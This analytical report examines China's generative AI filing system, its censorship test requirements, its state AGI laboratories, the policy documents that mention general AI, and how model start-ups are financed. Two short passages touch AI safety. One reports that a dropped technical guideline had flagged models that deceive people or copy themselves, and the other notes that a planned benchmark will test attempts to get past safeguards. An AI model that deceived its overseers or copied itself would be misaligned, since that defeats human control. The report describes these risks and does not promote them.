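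For the second filing, the company submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial cyberspace office test accounts so that officials or their contractors can try the model before launch. If they dislike its answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. Some lawyers said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said these offices only forward documents to the central regulator in Beijing, so practice may differ between provinces.

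Scholars disagree over whether registration amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say that many companies now merely register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts mostly support Sheehan. One of them said that a company cannot really fail, but it can remain stuck in the cycle of tests and corrections for a long time, and it cannot launch until it gets out.

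### What companies test

The most detailed description of the tests comes from a draft national standard of May 2024, which Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. The draft lists 31 risks in five categories, and its strictest requirements concern political content, though the final requirements may differ. Companies run these tests themselves, in addition to the ones officials conduct.

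General test questions check whether the model gives acceptable answers across all 31 risks. Refusal questions check whether it declines to answer, and cover only political and discriminatory content. The draft requires a bank of 2,000 questions and a refusal rate above 95% on those the model should refuse. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and reaching a 97% refusal rate, because provincial officials often demand more than the standard. Companies must update the questions every month to keep up with changes in censorship.

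The draft also requires developers to filter training data at several stages and to document where it came from. This means keeping the licence for open-source data and the contract for purchased data. Several lawyers doubted that regulators could enforce these rules, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could conceal non-compliant data.

An earlier technical document had told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help create biological weapons, but the draft standard dropped this passage. A model could therefore pass the draft's tests without anyone checking it for the dangerous abilities that most concern frontier AI researchers.

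Most of the newest products do not go through the full filing procedure. If an app simply uses a model that another company has already filed, its operator registers with the local cyberspace office instead. By October 31, 2026, regulators had accepted 1,245 services through full filing and 955 apps or features through local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local registration is growing faster, adding 224 entries in September and October, compared with 133 for full filing. These totals are not counts of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products.

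### Ernie Bot's wait in 2023

Baidu became the first large Chinese company to present a rival to ChatGPT when it unveiled Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, before the rules for generative AI services existed. Only invited users could try it at first. According to Singer and Sheehan, Baidu quietly lobbied to soften the regulator's April draft of the rules. The final rules took effect on August 15, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public on August 31.

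The public therefore waited five and a half months for Baidu's product. The measures were not in force for most of that time, so Baidu was mainly waiting for the government to finish the rules. The release came only 16 days after they took effect, which suggests that officials had begun to examine the product earlier. Outlook India, drawing on Reuters, reports that other Chinese companies also delayed chatbots for months in 2023 and released several major products once the rules took effect.

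Waiting deprived Baidu of users, revenue and feedback from a large audience. Baidu could still improve the model, because the measures did not restrict internal work and the company could already learn from invited users. Even without the measures, it might have started with a small group to find faults or limit the load on its servers. Ernie Bot is good evidence that regulation can delay a launch, but much weaker evidence that it delays research.

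### Six thousand registry records

Ernie Bot launched while the rules were still being written. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian studied what happened afterwards, using more than 6,000 official records up to November 2025. She combined two sets of records. One lists generative AI services and shows who developed or deployed them, where and when. The other lists the individual functions that companies built to generate text, images, audio or video, and she used it to compare the leading developers' strategies. She left out a third set, which covers recommendation feeds and other systems that do not generate content.

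Qian found that a filing typically takes two to five months, though individual cases vary widely. Filings for services that use an existing model without changing it usually take two to three months. Registry dates therefore lag behind the actual work, often by about three months. Filings of services that used existing models surged about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and filings of newly developed models surged about six months after the release. The longer delay reflects both engineering and review, because developers had to finish a model before submitting it.

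Private companies have filed most of the models every year since 2023. The registry included three models from China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, five from China Telecom and seven from the computer maker Inspur. Universities and public bodies mostly filed specialised systems, such as a civil engineering model from Tongji University and a legal model from a government information centre in Guangxi. DeepSeek and Moonshot were among the few leading private developers that concentrated on large general-purpose text models. Alibaba's filings ranged from business software to online shopping, and Tencent's leaned towards entertainment.

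Qian takes these patterns as evidence against a centrally directed race to AGI. They show that private companies lead in public products, but the registry is a poor guide to research. It omits systems that companies use internally, products sold only abroad and research that nobody offers to the public, including military work. A state laboratory could run a large AGI project without appearing in the registry. Counting registrations also gives a hospital chatbot the same weight as DeepSeek's main model.

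The registry also lists all versions of a model under one entry. DeepSeek released R1, V3.1 and V3.2 in 2025, and none added a record. A few developers filed updates separately in 2022 and 2023, but the practice did not last.

### Does filing slow frontier research?

The review takes two to five months, which is close to the capability gap that most estimates for 2026 put at three to eight months. But the leading developers seem to go through the full process only once for each family of models, so a wait in 2023 would not explain why a version released in 2026 is six months behind. If every new version needed a full filing, the review alone could explain much of the gap, and researchers studying chips would be looking for the cause in the wrong place.

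The draft standard calls for a new assessment after "important model updates and upgrades" without defining them, so companies may repeat some tests before each release. Officials also stay in contact with companies after launch and might ask for changes or a delay without leaving a record, in which case outsiders would see only a late release. Still, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released new versions so often in 2025 that a review of several months for each one seems very unlikely.

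The delay matters more for a company launching its first product. After finishing its model, it has to pay its staff for months before it can earn anything from the Chinese public. It can sell abroad or to businesses in the meantime, and Bit Wise expected some companies to do so. The filing system may therefore push new companies away from consumer products. If some gave up on general-purpose models, fewer could reach the frontier, but the registry does not record how many did.

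The regulator accepted 238 services in 2024 and 133 in September and October of 2026 alone, more than three times the 2024 monthly rate. Companies may not be waiting less, however, because applications may have grown just as quickly. In 2024, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was struggling to keep up and might reserve the full review for riskier models. In August that year, the regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to simplify the process and reduce costs for companies.

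Compliance takes staff and money even after approval. Companies must train their own data labellers, update test questions each month and monitor what users ask. Another draft standard would require at least 30% of labelling to concern security rather than the model's abilities. Bit Wise asks whether such rules impose huge costs but gives no estimate. Many of the costs would be similar for large and small companies, so they should burden DeepSeek more than Alibaba. However, small companies can buy filtering tools from firms such as NetEase.

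Content rules could also make the models worse. Filtering training data removes text that a model might have learned from, and training a model to refuse political questions can make it refuse harmless ones. Alibaba evidently saw the filtering as a problem. In April 2024, it asked regulators to avoid excessive control of training data and to rely more on checking what models produce. This would leave the model's training largely alone and put the censorship in a separate filter.

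Bit Wise describes these controls in detail but does not measure their effect on capability. That would require comparing versions of the same model trained with and without the filtered data. The capability tests are only weak evidence. When the US government tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model was far behind at rewriting programs and solving abstract puzzles. Political censorship is unlikely to be the main reason. The model's near parity on public mathematics tests also shows that a developer can follow the content rules and still build a strong reasoning model.

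Enforcement has focused on consumer products. In 2025, the regulator ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI, including products that companies had not filed. By that June, platforms working with Shanghai's cyberspace office had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The penalties the article describes mostly concerned content and missing filings. These problems affect app operators, and a laboratory training a frontier model can avoid them by filing once and maintaining its filters.

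On this evidence, the filing system delayed launches in 2023 and continues to burden new companies, but it probably explains little of the current gap between the leading Chinese and American models. That could change if the government starts reviewing each new model's capabilities.

### In force, in draft and under discussion

The government added several measures in 2026, but many of them are not yet binding. The table gives the latest known status of each.

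| Measure | Date | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | In force | Generative AI offered to the mainland public |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | In force | Support for basic AI research, ethics rules and risk monitoring |
| Rules on human-like AI services | April 2026 | Issued | Security assessments and algorithm filings |
| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Issued on a trial basis | Research and development |
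| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Issued as policy guidance | Development, use and oversight of agents |
| Safety standard for AI agents | July 2026 | Being drafted | Agents offered to the public |
| Stricter review before release | July 2026 | Reported talks | Models with sensitive technology |
| Safety standards and laws for a model's whole life | November 2026 | Planned | Development as well as use |

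Of the measures already issued, the ethics review comes closest to regulating frontier research. Mondaq reports that the August 2025 draft came with a list of projects that need a second review by outside experts, including research on highly autonomous decision-making systems. The list could cover advanced AI agents, depending on how officials define such systems. The revised Cybersecurity Law provides for both support for basic AI research and stronger safety oversight, according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*.

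The April rules on human-like services extend the existing approach to products such as AI companions. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that five agencies issued the rules. One human-like service was among the 133 services that completed a filing in September and October.

The May opinions on AI agents could eventually create a second filing system. For sensitive sectors, they call on regulators to decide where companies may use agents and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, they rely mainly on companies' own assessments, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. They also distinguish between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's permission, and decisions an agent may make alone.

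In translation, the opinions mostly direct agencies and companies to study, develop or improve things. Trivium China likewise describes them as high-level opinions that lay the groundwork for regulation. Outlook India describes them as rules that require developers to detect and block improper behaviour by AI agents, but the translated text is looser than that. The opinions' stated purpose is to carry out the AI+ plan, so in the near term they probably do more to encourage the use of agents than to restrict research on them.

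A mandatory standard would be more forceful, and in July 2026 China's standards authority approved the drafting of one, which will set basic security requirements for agents that companies offer to the public, as 宜欣 (2026) reports in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*. China Mobile and two technical institutes are leading the work under the cyberspace regulator. They are supposed to turn broad safety principles into requirements that a laboratory can test, which regulators could then use to decide which products may enter the market. A research centre under the industry ministry is also building a safety benchmark for generative AI, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Like the 2024 draft standard, it will cover 31 risks in five categories, but it will also include deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which the draft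 did not require.

The standards that the market regulator presented on November 24, 2026, affect Chinese laboratories less. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the regulator said China had led work on 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. It had also proposed an international guideline on risks such as deepfakes and the poisoning of models with bad data. The standards and the guideline are mainly meant to shape practice abroad and spread the use of AI, and they create no new approval step for Chinese models.

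The talks that could matter most for frontier developers became public in July, when Huang and Li reported in The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials were considering a stricter review of models before release. If reviewers found sensitive technology, they could make the laboratory postpone the release or deny access to certain users, such as foreign entities. The sources said the talks were at an early stage.

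Unlike the present filing system, such a review would look for valuable or dangerous technology, which the most advanced models would be most likely to contain. A new version could also raise new concerns, so developers could not rely on an approval from years before. Even then, the review would delay releases first. It would slow research mainly if laboratories lost revenue or could no longer publish their methods and learn from others who build on them.

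Planned legislation may go further and cover development directly. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the NDRC, said the commission was speeding up work on laws to supervise AI throughout a model's life, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. The plans include safety standards, ethical guidelines, and rules for data, computing power and algorithms. Wang also called on developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To reduce the burden, the government intends to give companies time to adapt and let them test products in regulatory sandboxes, where they can make mistakes under supervision. The effect on research would depend largely on whether lawmakers keep the 2023 exemption for models not offered to the public.

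## State laboratories and official plans for AGI

The Chinese state also funds its own AI research. Three public laboratories matter most for general-purpose AI: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). In 2021 the Beijing academy had the largest language model in China. By 2026, however, evaluators were comparing American models almost entirely with those of Chinese companies. The laboratories still matter in a dispute among foreign analysts over whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI.

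### The three laboratories

The science ministry and Beijing's city government backed the founding of the Beijing academy, a non-profit body, in November 2018. Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including Baidu and ByteDance took part. Its first chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, had run the software company Kingsoft, and its first director, Huang Tiejun, was a professor at Peking University. Scientists could work on the academy's projects while keeping their university posts, and many of those on its biggest project came from Tsinghua.

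That project was WuDao, whose second version, released in June 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. This overstates the difference between the two models, because WuDao used only a small part of its parameters for each token. Still, a public body had organised a very large training run well over a year before ChatGPT came out. The academy has since moved towards work that supports other developers, such as models for searching text and software that lets one AI model run on chips from several makers. It also builds models for robots.

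The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in July 2020 with the city government's support. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, had founded the facial-recognition company SenseTime. Zhou Bowen, who had led AI work at the online retailer JD.com, took over after Tang died in December 2023. The laboratory works with universities such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. It publishes the InternLM language models, the InternVL models for text and images, and tools for testing other developers' models.

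In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work. The laboratory joined its own image model to Alibaba's language model, Qwen3-235B, and trained the combined model on five trillion more tokens, about half of them scientific. Intern-S1 has 28 billion active parameters, so this extra training took about 8×10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that training Qwen3-235B took nearly six times as much computation.

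BIGAI is the only one of the three with general intelligence in its name. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) dates its founding to 2020. Beijing's municipal Party committee and government guided its creation, with backing from the ministries of science and education and with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Its founder and director is Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute is assigned to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities.

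### Zhu Songchun's alternative to larger language models

BIGAI chose not to build very large language models like those of OpenAI and Google, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Zhu calls his alternative "small data, big task". He wants a machine that learns from a few examples, rather than from an enormous amount of text, and then copes with many situations, as a child does. Such a machine would need some grasp of physics, cause and effect, and what people intend. It would also need values, so that it has reasons to act without instructions.

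Zhu compares language models to a parrot, which can repeat speech without knowing what the words refer to. He wants to build systems that are more like a crow in a city with a nut it cannot crack. The crow notices that cars crush things, drops the nut on a crossing and waits for the traffic to stop before it collects the pieces. It has no large set of examples to learn from, and solves the problem by combining a few observations to reach its goal.

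In January 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a simulated girl in a virtual home, and compared the character's abilities with those of a three- or four-year-old. Tong Tong can tidy a room or wipe up spilled milk without being told to. It is hard to judge how much progress this represents, because the demonstration has no obvious equivalent among the mathematics and programming tests used for language models. Those models have also become much better at long chains of reasoning since Zhu founded the institute, which weakens the comparison with a parrot.

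Like Zhu, other leading Chinese scientists do not expect language models alone to lead to general AI, according to *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025). One popular alternative is embodied AI, which is built into robots, drones, vehicles and other physical systems. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a nationwide move in this direction and treats it as a route to AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes similar work at state-funded institutes in that city. Johnson notes that Shanghai's programme of April 2025 listed embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of general AI.

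Spreading public money over several routes to AGI is a sensible hedge if nobody knows which one works. If larger language models turn out to be the right route, the hedge will have diverted researchers and chips from them. This diversion has probably been modest so far. Large models still receive a significant part of Chinese AI investment, as Hannas, Chang and Chou acknowledge, and companies make most of them with their own money.

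### From the Beijing academy to the start-ups

Some of the people who built WuDao later built AI models at companies. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, had helped found Zhipu in 2019. Liu Zhiyuan, another Tsinghua professor on WuDao, helped found ModelBest, which makes small language models. Yang Zhilin, who also contributed to WuDao, founded Moonshot in 2023.

Ideas also moved from Tsinghua and the Beijing academy to companies. Zhipu's GLM models are named after a training method that researchers at the two institutions introduced in a 2021 paper. The method removes stretches of text and trains a model to fill them in. Tang, a founder of Zhipu, and Yang, who later founded Moonshot, both worked on the paper.

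Researchers continue to move from universities to companies. Johnson reports that the investment company Shanda recruited Dai Jifeng, an associate professor at Tsinghua, to build an AGI venture that would compete with DeepSeek. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises better rules for researchers who take leave to start a business or hold a second paid job. The government evidently accepts that its scientists will work for companies and wants to make it easier for them to do so.

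A public laboratory can therefore speed up frontier research without a frontier model of its own. WuDao gave researchers practice with very large models when few Chinese companies were paying for such work. Nobody can say how much later Zhipu or Moonshot would have appeared without it. Yang, for example, also had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States.

### Why the strongest models come from companies

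A shortage of compute is the most obvious reason. Alibaba and Tencent together spent 120 billion yuan in a single quarter of 2026, twice the size of the national AI fund. Public laboratories can apply for subsidised computing, but RAND criticises officials for allocating chips inefficiently. Beijing's city government recognised the shortage in May 2023, when it proposed pooling computing power from several cloud providers. Laboratories may be adapting by building models on companies' open weights, as with Intern-S1, which lets them skip the most expensive stage of training.

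Lack of knowledge is a less likely reason. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, compared the two countries' publications in AI and computer science and found that the delay before Chinese researchers took up American topics had disappeared by 2018. Chinese papers still trailed in quality, measured partly by citations. Chinese academics thus knew early what the field was working on. Training a frontier model also takes more engineers and chips than a university grant usually covers.

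The evidence on pay is indirect. Start-ups can offer researchers shares, which non-profit laboratories don't have. In the Five-Year Plan, the government also tells institutions to stop setting pay and resources simply by a scientist's titles, which suggests that they do this now. A talented 28-year-old engineer has few titles, but DeepSeek or Moonshot can base that person's pay on how well their code works.

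How institutions judge researchers may matter as much. In *China's research paper boom could be a 'false prosperity', academician warns*, Ling reports that Zhang Hong, a biologist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has criticised what he calls resource-driven research. Zhang considers it inefficient to rely on ever more funding, staff and data to produce papers. He says money goes to a few powerful scientists, and young ones learn to join well-funded teams instead of pursuing their own questions. *Bureaucratization of scientific research in China*, which reproduces a summary of his essay, mentions Zhu as an example of the celebrated returnee. Zhu reportedly said that only China would give him the resources for his vision of AI.

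Zhang is writing about science in general, and Zhu's example supports two opposite conclusions. Concentrated funding may leave younger researchers short of money, but it also let BIGAI spend years on an approach that a venture investor would probably have abandoned after ChatGPT. Some researchers have more freedom to choose problems than others, and at BIGAI the director chose the approach.

Companies had overtaken the Beijing academy well before the United States added it to the Entity List in March 2025, so American sanctions explain less of its lag behind them than one might expect. The listing means that suppliers need a licence to sell the academy American goods or technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke complain in The Wire China that it made cooperation between the two countries harder. The United States had listed Zhipu two months earlier, and Zhipu's later models still stayed within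 several months of the American frontier.

### How administrators' power changes research

The most careful evidence on power in Chinese research comes from the social sciences. *Power and the Direction of Research* (Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou, 2022) examines what happens to academics' work when their department gets a new head. Heads in Chinese universities control budgets and promotions and can dismiss staff without a merit review. The data cover 42,395 academics at 109 leading universities from 1990 to 2019, and about 5.3 million papers. Each academic had an average of 1.8 changes of head.

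To compare two papers, Acemoglu and colleagues gave each word in an abstract a weight: its frequency in that abstract, multiplied by the logarithm of one over the share of all abstracts that contain it. Rare words therefore counted for more. Two abstracts scored high if they had the same heavily weighted words. For each academic and head, the yearly score was the closest match between any paper the academic published that year and any paper the head had published up to then. They then estimated this equation:

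Y(i,t) = Σ ψ(l) · D(l,i,t) + α(i) + λ(t) + v(i,t)

Y is the score of pair i in year t. D equals one if the head took office l years earlier, with l running from three years before the appointment to four years after. α removes permanent differences between pairs, λ removes changes that affected everyone in a given year, and v is the error. Each ψ measures how much closer the academic's work was to the head's than in the year before the appointment.

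The scores did not rise before a new head arrived. Afterwards they rose by about 7% and stayed higher for at least four years. Acemoglu and colleagues put the increase at 81% of the similarity between two randomly chosen colleagues who had never coauthored a paper.

Academics did not move towards the research of new heads in the same discipline at other universities, or of winners of a prestigious national award. They should have done so if they had simply taken the appointment as a sign that the head's field was promising. They moved furthest towards heads who had published little. Party secretaries with an academic record had about three times the effect of ordinary heads, although that estimate is imprecise. In Singapore, where universities follow British and American models, 58 changes of head had no such effect.

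The shift also affected quality. After a less productive head replaced a more productive one, academics' papers received 19.7% fewer citations on average. When a more productive head took over, citations rose by 7.6%. The difference came entirely from the papers closest to the new head's own work. This design cannot measure the total harm from the heads' power, because every academic in the data always had a head.

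Jia, Nie and Xiao (2019), in *Power and Publications in Chinese Academia*, found a related pattern among economics deans. New deans published 0.7 more articles a year and co-wrote the extra ones with colleagues at the same university, often outside their own earlier field. The effect was smaller at top universities.

Several of these results suggest a weaker effect in AI. Acemoglu and colleagues also found the smallest shift in the highest-ranked departments, which include Tsinghua's computer science department. The shift tended to be smaller in disciplines with less ideological disagreement, such as the natural sciences, though the statistical evidence for that link is weak (p = 0.097). AI researchers can also use benchmarks to identify a bad idea within weeks, rather than waiting years for citations.

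However, AI research depends on compute. A researcher who disagrees with a laboratory's director may not get the chips to test an idea, while an economist who disagrees with the dean can still write a paper. Company founders have the same power over their staff, but start-ups and state laboratories probably differ in what happens after a mistake. A start-up that backs the wrong approach loses customers and investors, while a public laboratory can carry on for as long as officials support it. That would make state laboratories slower to change direction, but no study has measured this in AI.

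### What official documents mean by general AI

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general-purpose" and the other four mean "artificial intelligence". Translators can write "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and one participant in the online forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* preferred "general-purpose artificial intelligence". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) cautions that the Chinese phrase does not necessarily have the same associations as the English one.

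Local governments have often used it in this broader sense. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of "general AI" that drew more than 120 companies. Anhui province co-hosted another with over 300 project teams, some of which could win subsidies if they moved there. Since nobody had a machine as capable as a person, the organisers must have been asking for uses of large models, such as customer-service chatbots. BIGAI, whose work includes Zhu's artificial child, plainly uses the same six characters to mean something close to the English term.

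| Document | Wording on general AI | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | Mathematical models and theory for "general AI" | Research, industry and rules |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | "Exploring new paths" to general AI | Compute, data, large models and their uses |
| AI+ plan, August 2025 | No direct reference | Spreading AI through the economy |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "Explore development paths" for general AI | Self-reliance and use of AI |

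The wording of the Five-Year Plan closely resembles wording that Beijing's city government used three years earlier. By new paths, the city meant embodied and brain-inspired systems. If the national planners borrowed both the phrase and its meaning, they probably had alternatives like Zhu's in mind at least as much as ever larger language models.

### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the strongest claim. He argues that AGI has been a research aim since the 2017 plan, which also called for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. From 2020 Beijing and other local governments set up AGI institutes and programmes. In April 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI, and the AI+ plan followed in August. Johnson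 sees frontier research and the use of AI throughout the economy as parts of one strategy, because use brings money and political support and research brings independence from foreign technology.

The local programmes are real, and BIGAI alone shows that public money goes to AGI research. Johnson's argument about the central government is weaker. He concedes that Xi did not use the term "AGI" in 2018, and he reads the 2025 speech as a tacit endorsement. The passages he quotes from the AI+ plan concern scientific models, AI agents and companies organised around AI. He calls these capabilities "AGI-adjacent", a label broad enough to cover almost any ambitious AI policy.

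His point that use and research support each other is harder to dismiss, since sales of current models help pay for the next ones. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. So money that officials spend on applications can pay for AGI research even if they have no interest in it.

RAND finds that discussion of AI is less abstract in Beijing than in Washington and centres on economic and industrial uses. The government's goal for 2030 is an AI industry worth $100 billion that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other sectors. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke go further and argue that China is not racing to AGI at all. They found no sign of a large state project like the Manhattan Project, and report that most of the influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes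 the United States as obsessed with AGI and China as having several different priorities.

Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies offers a Chinese version of this view in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Lu contrasts an American path centred on models with a Chinese one that treats general AI as infrastructure. The American path may produce breakthroughs sooner but could stall if its one main method fails. The Chinese path pursues several methods, which requires more coordination and makes breakthroughs less predictable. Lu also states that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. The Five-Year Plan, published three months earlier, contains a phrase that can be read as meaning AGI, so Lu either overlooked it or does not read it that way.

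The half-sentence on AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan is the newest evidence, and both sides can cite it. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, which is true only if similar wording from 2017 did not refer to AGI. Trivium China takes the verb "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that larger models are the only way forward, or does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea.

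A participant in the forum thread argued that the phrase matters more in a Five-Year Plan than it did in 2017, because provincial leaders' promotion usually depends on such plans. But officials respond most readily to goals their superiors can measure, and the plan has no target for AGI. None of its 20 headline indicators measures what AI models can do. The closest is core digital industries' share of GDP, which the plan aims to raise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030.

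Assessments differ on how much priority the 15th Five-Year Plan gives AI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone remarkably subdued for a country whose developers made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models at the time. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* counted 30 mentions of AI and judged that the subject had clearly risen in importance. Caixin was comparing the plan with the industry's success, while the newsletter was comparing it with the previous plan. Their views are closer than they first appear, since the newsletter also observes that the earlier plan treated AI mainly as frontier science and the new one treats it mainly as something to put to use. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* reaches a similar conclusion.

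Two less prominent passages in the plan support Johnson's side. The list of brain science projects includes building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which is a firmer commitment than exploring a path. The chapter on computing calls for feasibility studies of extremely large AI computing clusters. A cluster that the government built and reserved for training a single general-purpose model would be much better evidence of a state AGI project than any phrase. One that rented capacity to hundreds of companies would fit the application view equally well.

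Judging by the documents so far, Beijing funds AGI research as one of many bets, and its main policy is to spread existing AI. RAND, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, therefore make the stronger case about national priorities, while Johnson and CSET are right that a serious research effort exists below that level. The plan also directs research projects, data and skilled people towards companies and promises leading companies more say over technical choices. Under these instructions, even a government set on AGI would depend largely on private developers to build it.

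## Model start-ups and investors who want their money back

Training a frontier model takes a great deal of money before anyone knows whether the model will sell. American venture funds invest in many such companies and usually accept the loss if one fails. Most Chinese venture contracts contain a redemption clause, which lets investors demand their money back, usually if the company misses a deadline for listing on a stock exchange. Many also make the founder personally liable for the repayment. Of the six Chinese model start-ups that became prominent in 2023, 01.AI and Baichuan later stopped competing to build the largest models. Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun continued, and Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

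### Why investors became cautious

Foreign funds paid for much of China's first internet boom, including the early growth of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. These funds expected many of their companies to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018, but only about 20% in 2023.

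The government's campaign against technology companies in 2021 made even the most successful ones look insecure. Regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive behaviour, and the campaign spread to Tencent and Meituan. Regulators also opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi around the time of its New York listing and pulled its apps from app stores, and Didi later had to leave the exchange. A venture fund relies on a few very large successes to cover its losses, so the campaign mattered even to funds that owned no shares in these companies.

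American policy then drove out more foreign money. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. By the time the order took effect in January 2025, many firms had already split off or shrunk their Chinese businesses. According to Wang, funds that raise money in dollars fell from nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

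Dollar investors did not disappear as completely as this suggests. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) worked on about 250 venture and private equity deals in 2025, and 34% of them were in dollars. Wang's figure covers new money raised by funds, while Han Kun's covers money invested in companies, some of which the funds had probably raised years earlier. About a tenth of Han Kun's deals involved companies that operate mainly in the United States.

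Domestic private investors could not fill the gap because rules from 2018 had restricted the wealth-management products that supplied much of their money. By 2024, venture fundraising was at its lowest in almost a decade, and state-owned investors provided 82% of new money from limited partners.

Investors also found it harder to sell their shares. According to Deloitte figures cited in Caixin's *China’s PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024), 35 Chinese companies raised $13.7 billion by listing in the United States in 2020, while 37 raised $827 million in 2023. China's securities regulator tightened its approval of new listings in August 2023. Mainland listings fell by 30% that year to 318, and the money they raised fell by 40% to 373.9 billion yuan. In the first half of 2024, Chinese companies raised 48.3 billion yuan from listings worldwide,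 78.6% less than a year earlier.

Many Chinese funds don't have time to wait for the market to recover. A yuan fund often has to return its investors' money after five to seven years, while an American fund typically runs for about ten. Zhipu listed six and a half years after it was founded. A five-year fund that backed it at the start would have had to sell its shares privately or extend its term.

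Fund managers' pay adds to the pressure. According to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025), a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, managers usually receive a fifth of the profits, but only after the fund's investors, its limited partners, have earned 8%. A manager whose companies cannot go public therefore has a strong reason to seek that return by other means.

### From a missed listing to a debt

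Suppose a fund buys shares in a model start-up for 100 million yuan. The contract gives the company five years to list and sets simple interest at 8% a year. The company spends the money on computing power and engineers. If it lists in time, the redemption right normally ends and the fund keeps its shares, which may be worth many times what it paid. If the company misses the deadline, the fund can keep its shares and hope, or hand them back and demand repayment. Five years of interest comes to 40 million yuan, so the claim is:

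100 million × (1 + 0.08 × 5) = 140 million yuan

With compound interest it would be 147 million. The company may have trained a good model and become more valuable in the meantime, but it has spent the cash.

One investor's claim can trigger others. Suppose a second fund put in 50 million yuan two years after the first, on the same terms. Its deadline is still two years away, but about a third of the redemption clauses in Han Kun's deals let an investor demand repayment as soon as another investor does. With such a clause, the second fund could claim 62 million yuan right away, and the company would owe 202 million in all. Each fund has a reason to claim early, like depositors in a bank run, because there may be nothing left for the last one.

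The terms in this example are close to the average. Simple interest in Han Kun's 2025 contracts averaged 8.03%, down from 9.73% in 2017. The 2025 average is almost exactly the return that fund managers must deliver before they share in profits. Under 83% of the clauses, investors could demand redemption if the company missed a listing deadline. About 40% of those deadlines were between three and five years, and a slightly larger share were longer than five years.

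Investors can often redeem their shares for other reasons, such as a serious breach of contract or the founder's departure. Some clauses require the company, and often its founder, to compensate investors if a change in Chinese regulation makes the business illegal.

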